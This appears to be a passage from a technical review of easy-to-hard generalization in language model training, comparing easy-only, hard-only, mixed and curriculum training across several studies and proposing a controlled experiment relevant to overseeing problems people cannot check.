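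A successful curriculum is not evidence that training on easy problems alone would work. If a curriculum raises accuracy on ten-step problems from 20% to 60%, the whole gain may have come from its last stage, where the model practised on ten-step problems with known answers. In Motwani and colleagues' experiment, for example, the curriculum made the model better at long chains of maths problems, while training on single problems hardly helped.

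### Early successes with easy labels

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models that had learned from easy questions, from hard questions or from none. They measured

recovered share = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

where each term is accuracy on hard questions. If the three accuracies are 57%, 60% and 50%, easy training recovers 70% of the benefit of hard training. On four sets of science, maths and trivia questions, the share was usually between 70% and 100%. It fell as the gap in difficulty widened. On college science questions, examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% and examples from third grade recovered 57%.

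The models learned from few examples, at most ten in a prompt or 160 in most training runs. Hase and colleagues think the easy examples drew out knowledge from pretraining rather than teaching new skills. Easy examples can therefore recover a large share of the gain from hard ones even when the hard ones also taught little. If each raised accuracy from 50% to 51%, the share would be 100%.

Easy labels also tend to be cheaper and more accurate. Suppose a team can spend 320 units on labels. An easy label costs one unit and is wrong 10% of the time, and a hard label costs two units and is wrong 20% of the time.

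| Plan | Easy labels | Hard labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 320 | 0 | 288 easy |
| Curriculum, with half the budget on each | 160 | 80 | 144 easy, 64 hard |
| Hard only | 0 | 160 | 128 hard |

Suppose a correct easy label is worth t times as much as a correct hard one for accuracy on hard problems. If these values simply add up and wrong labels do no harm, easy-only training is worth 288t, the curriculum 144t + 64, and hard-only training 128. All three are equal when t is about 0.44. Easy-only training is best above that value and hard-only training is best below it, with the curriculum second in both cases. The curriculum can be best only if the two kinds of example help each other, for instance if practice on easy problems lets the model reach a reward it would otherwise rarely get. If nobody can label hard problems, the curriculum isn't possible.

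Hase and colleagues tested labeling cost and labeling errors separately. When hard labels cost twice as much as easy ones, training on easy data gave higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. Easy data was also better on high-school and college science once 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong. Neither test included a mixture of easy and hard data.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, added hard problems without solutions to the easy training data. They used competition maths problems with five difficulty levels and kept the solutions only for levels 1 to 3. They trained a reward model to judge the individual steps of solutions to the easy problems, then used it to score the main model's attempts at problems of every level. Reinforcement learning with these scores raised the share of 500 test problems that a 7-billion-parameter model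 solved from 28.8% to 34.0%. An earlier model trained on all five levels had reached 33.0%.

Most of that gain came from the easy levels, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On the hard levels, it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%. The scores imply about 262 hard test problems, so the model solved roughly three more of them. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, accuracy on the hard levels was also 16.0% without the hard questions, but it fell to 10.7% when Sun and colleagues added them. They also chose checkpoints using validation problems from all five levels, so some hard answers influenced the result.

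The reward model was more useful for choosing among finished answers. In a coding test, a 34-billion-parameter model trained only on introductory problems solved 6.0% of interview-level problems in one attempt. It solved 10.7% when a reward model, also trained only on introductory problems, picked the best of 16 attempts.

### How quickly the transfer fades

Other experiments found much less transfer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), models trained on easy chess puzzles improved on easy puzzles but underperformed on hard ones.

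Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty more finely. They collected the answers of thousands of language models to six sets of questions and fitted a formula from educational testing:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

If a model's ability θ equals a question's difficulty β, its chance of answering correctly is 50%. If θ is one unit higher than β, the chance is 73%. Kordi and colleagues sorted each set of questions into ten equal bins by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one bin at a time and tested it on the others. Transfer was strongest between neighbouring bins and weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. Sometimes accuracy fell below its level before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of academic questions, models trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins, but their performance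 deteriorated from about the middle of the difficulty range upwards.

The smallest dataset had only about 76 questions per bin, so a single accuracy figure could easily be off by six points. The general pattern is more reliable because it appeared in seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Part of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues is about what "hard" means. Human measures of difficulty had little to do with difficulty for models. The rank correlation between the number of reasoning steps and model difficulty was 0.49 on school maths problems and −0.08 on competition problems. Kordi and colleagues argue that many questions people find hard are easy for models, which would make transfer look stronger than it is. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Hase and colleagues also used one model-based measure and found similar transfer.

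For oversight, however, human difficulty matters more, because it determines which problems people can check. Easy-only training is well suited to questions that are hard for people but easy for models. The worrying problems are those that people can't check and the model can't yet solve, and for these the results of Kordi and colleagues are the better guide.

### Ordering the problems that people can check

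A team with answers only for easy problems could still order those problems by difficulty, hoping the model would also improve on harder ones. Mordig, Opedal and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* with six language models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. They generated three kinds of problem, trained the models on the lower difficulty levels of each, and tested them on higher levels.

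| Problems | What sets the level | Levels in training | Harder levels in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained word problems | inference steps | 1–5 | 6–18 |
| Totals | quantities to add | 2–10 | 11–19 |
| Knights and knaves | characters | 3–6 | 7–10 |

In a two-step chain, Joshua has 15 metres of rope and receives 14 more. He then has 5 metres more than Alex, so Alex has 24 metres. The third kind of problem involves knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The solver has to work out who is which from what they say about each other.

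The experiment compared five orders:

- uniform sampling of all the training levels;
- one level at a time, from easy to hard;
- one level at a time, from hard to easy;
- the easiest level first, with harder levels added to it;
- the hardest level first, with easier levels added to it.

Within each dataset and training method, every order had the same number of updates. For GRPO on the chained problems, that number was 192, calculated from the batch size and schedule. The table shows accuracy (%) on chains of 11 to 18 steps, at least twice as long as any in training.

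| Model | Before training | GRPO, uniform | GRPO, easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 3 | 27 | 28 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 69 | 75 | 76 |

On sums of 16 to 19 quantities, the smallest Llama model's accuracy rose from 0% to 53% with uniform sampling and to 52% with the easy-to-hard order. No order was consistently best across the models and datasets, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning. The average length of the models' answers was also nearly the same for every order, which suggests that order didn't change how much reasoning they did.

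The easy-to-hard schedule even had a small advantage. Because it repeated its last stage, a third of its training on the chained problems was at five steps, the level closest to the test, compared with a fifth under uniform sampling.

The training method mattered much more than the order. GRPO generally raised accuracy on the harder levels if the model could already solve some of the problems. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions sometimes lowered that accuracy below the starting model's on the totals and the knights-and-knaves puzzles. The reward may not be the only reason for this difference, because GRPO updated all the model's parameters, while fine-tuning updated only a small set of added ones.

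Mordig and colleagues list several limits of their study. Generated problems lack the ambiguity and noise of real ones. The study used medium-sized models and a fixed training budget, so a curriculum might have sped up learning without changing final performance. It also tested only schedules fixed in advance, and an adaptive one might do better.

None of the runs included training on problems from the harder test levels, which is the more important limit for oversight. All five orders used only easy problems, so the null result isn't evidence against a curriculum that goes on to hard problems with answers. It does suggest that sorting the checkable problems won't extend what a model learns from them.

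GRPO's large gains are encouraging for training on easy problems alone, but a longer chain only needs more steps of the same kind. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) shows how much the type of difference between training and test problems can matter. Models trained on simpler planning tasks improved on more complex ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning. But when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, the gain was close to zero or negative.

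### Experiments that come close to a full comparison

A full comparison would use the same training budget for easy-only training, a mixture of all difficulty levels and an easy-to-hard curriculum, and test each on hard problems. Such experiments are rare. Motwani and colleagues ran all three, but their run on the mixture seems to have failed.

*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared all three kinds of model in a better-controlled experiment. It used generated stories in which objects change hands and people are related to one another. A problem gets harder as more events affect the object in question (depth) or as more distracting events surround it (complexity). A model with 107 million parameters was first trained on 3.2 million easy stories, then with GRPO on 220,000 tasks chosen in one of several ways.

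Uniform sampling beat a three-stage easy-to-hard curriculum by 3.7 percentage points when the stages were ordered by complexity and by 6.1 when they were ordered by depth. A six-stage curriculum did even worse. Hard-to-easy order did slightly better than easy-to-hard, trailing uniform sampling by 2.0 and 4.3 points. Zhu and colleagues think that each change of stage makes the model forget earlier material and use part of its training budget to adapt.

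These scores average over easy and hard problems. Zhu and colleagues note that the easy-to-hard schedules did help in the harder regions, so uniform sampling's lead may be smaller, or absent, on the hardest problems. Even the uniform runs followed an easy-to-hard path overall, because they began with training on easy stories. Each result comes from a single training run, and Zhu and colleagues warn against treating gaps of a few points as a firm ranking.

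The model trained only on easy problems kept practicing the kinds of problems it could already solve, and it generally gained less than models trained on problems of medium difficulty. On harder problems that asked for a missing event, its chance of success within 128 attempts was 0.7 points lower than before GRPO. The paper's main comparisons are between easy-only training and other fixed selections, and between the curricula and uniform sampling, so they don't show how far easy-only training falls short of a curriculum on the same hard problems.

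Other recent experiments cover parts of the comparison:

| Experiment | Easy only | Hard only | All levels mixed | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kordi and colleagues | yes | yes | no | no |
| *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* | no | no | yes | yes |
| *Every Coin Has Two Sides* | yes | yes | yes | no |
| *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* | no | yes | yes | no |

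*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a model attempts problems and a stronger teacher model corrects it. Models trained only on school maths, or only on very hard maths, generally did worse than models trained on a varied mixture. The teacher supervised the hard problems, so this doesn't show what would happen without a teacher.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning was much slower on hard problems alone than on the full dataset. But when given 128 attempts per problem, the model trained only on hard problems solved more of the problems the starting model could not than the model trained on the full dataset did. Easy problems tended to produce larger gradients, so including them may limit progress on hard ones.

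A curriculum could still be valuable if it reduced the number of hard examples that need labels. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025), which introduced E2H Reasoner, claims such a saving on a block-stacking puzzle. Every method trained on 12,800 samples in total. One version of the curriculum used 3,580 hard samples and did better than training on hard samples alone. But uniform sampling over four difficulty levels used only 3,200 hard samples, so the curriculum saved hard samples only compared with hard-only training.

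### The missing experiment

The experiment that would settle the comparison starts from one model and a set of problems sorted by whether people can check them. Four runs would get the same compute, and a fifth would measure what hard labels add by themselves:

| Run | Supervised problems | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Easy only | easy | random |
| Easy with unlabelled hard problems | easy | random, with a learned reward model for the hard ones |
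| Mixture | easy and a few hard | random |
| Curriculum | the same easy and hard problems as the mixture | easy to hard |
| Hard only | the same few hard problems | random |

The number of hard labels should vary, for instance from 10 to 10,000, with several random seeds at each size. The mixture and the curriculum should also train on each difficulty level equally often, so that only the order differs. For the two runs without hard labels, the experimenters would have to choose settings and checkpoints using easy problems alone. They would still need hard answers for the final test, but those answers would not influence training.

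The test should include hard problems like the labelled ones and harder problems not used in any training run. Comparing the easy-only run with the mixture would show how much hard labels help, and comparing the mixture with the curriculum would show how much order helps. If the curriculum's lead were largest when hard labels were few, ordering would help teams that can check only a handful of hard problems. If the easy-only run did about as well as the others on the hardest test problems, that would be some reason to trust it on problems whose answers nobody can check.
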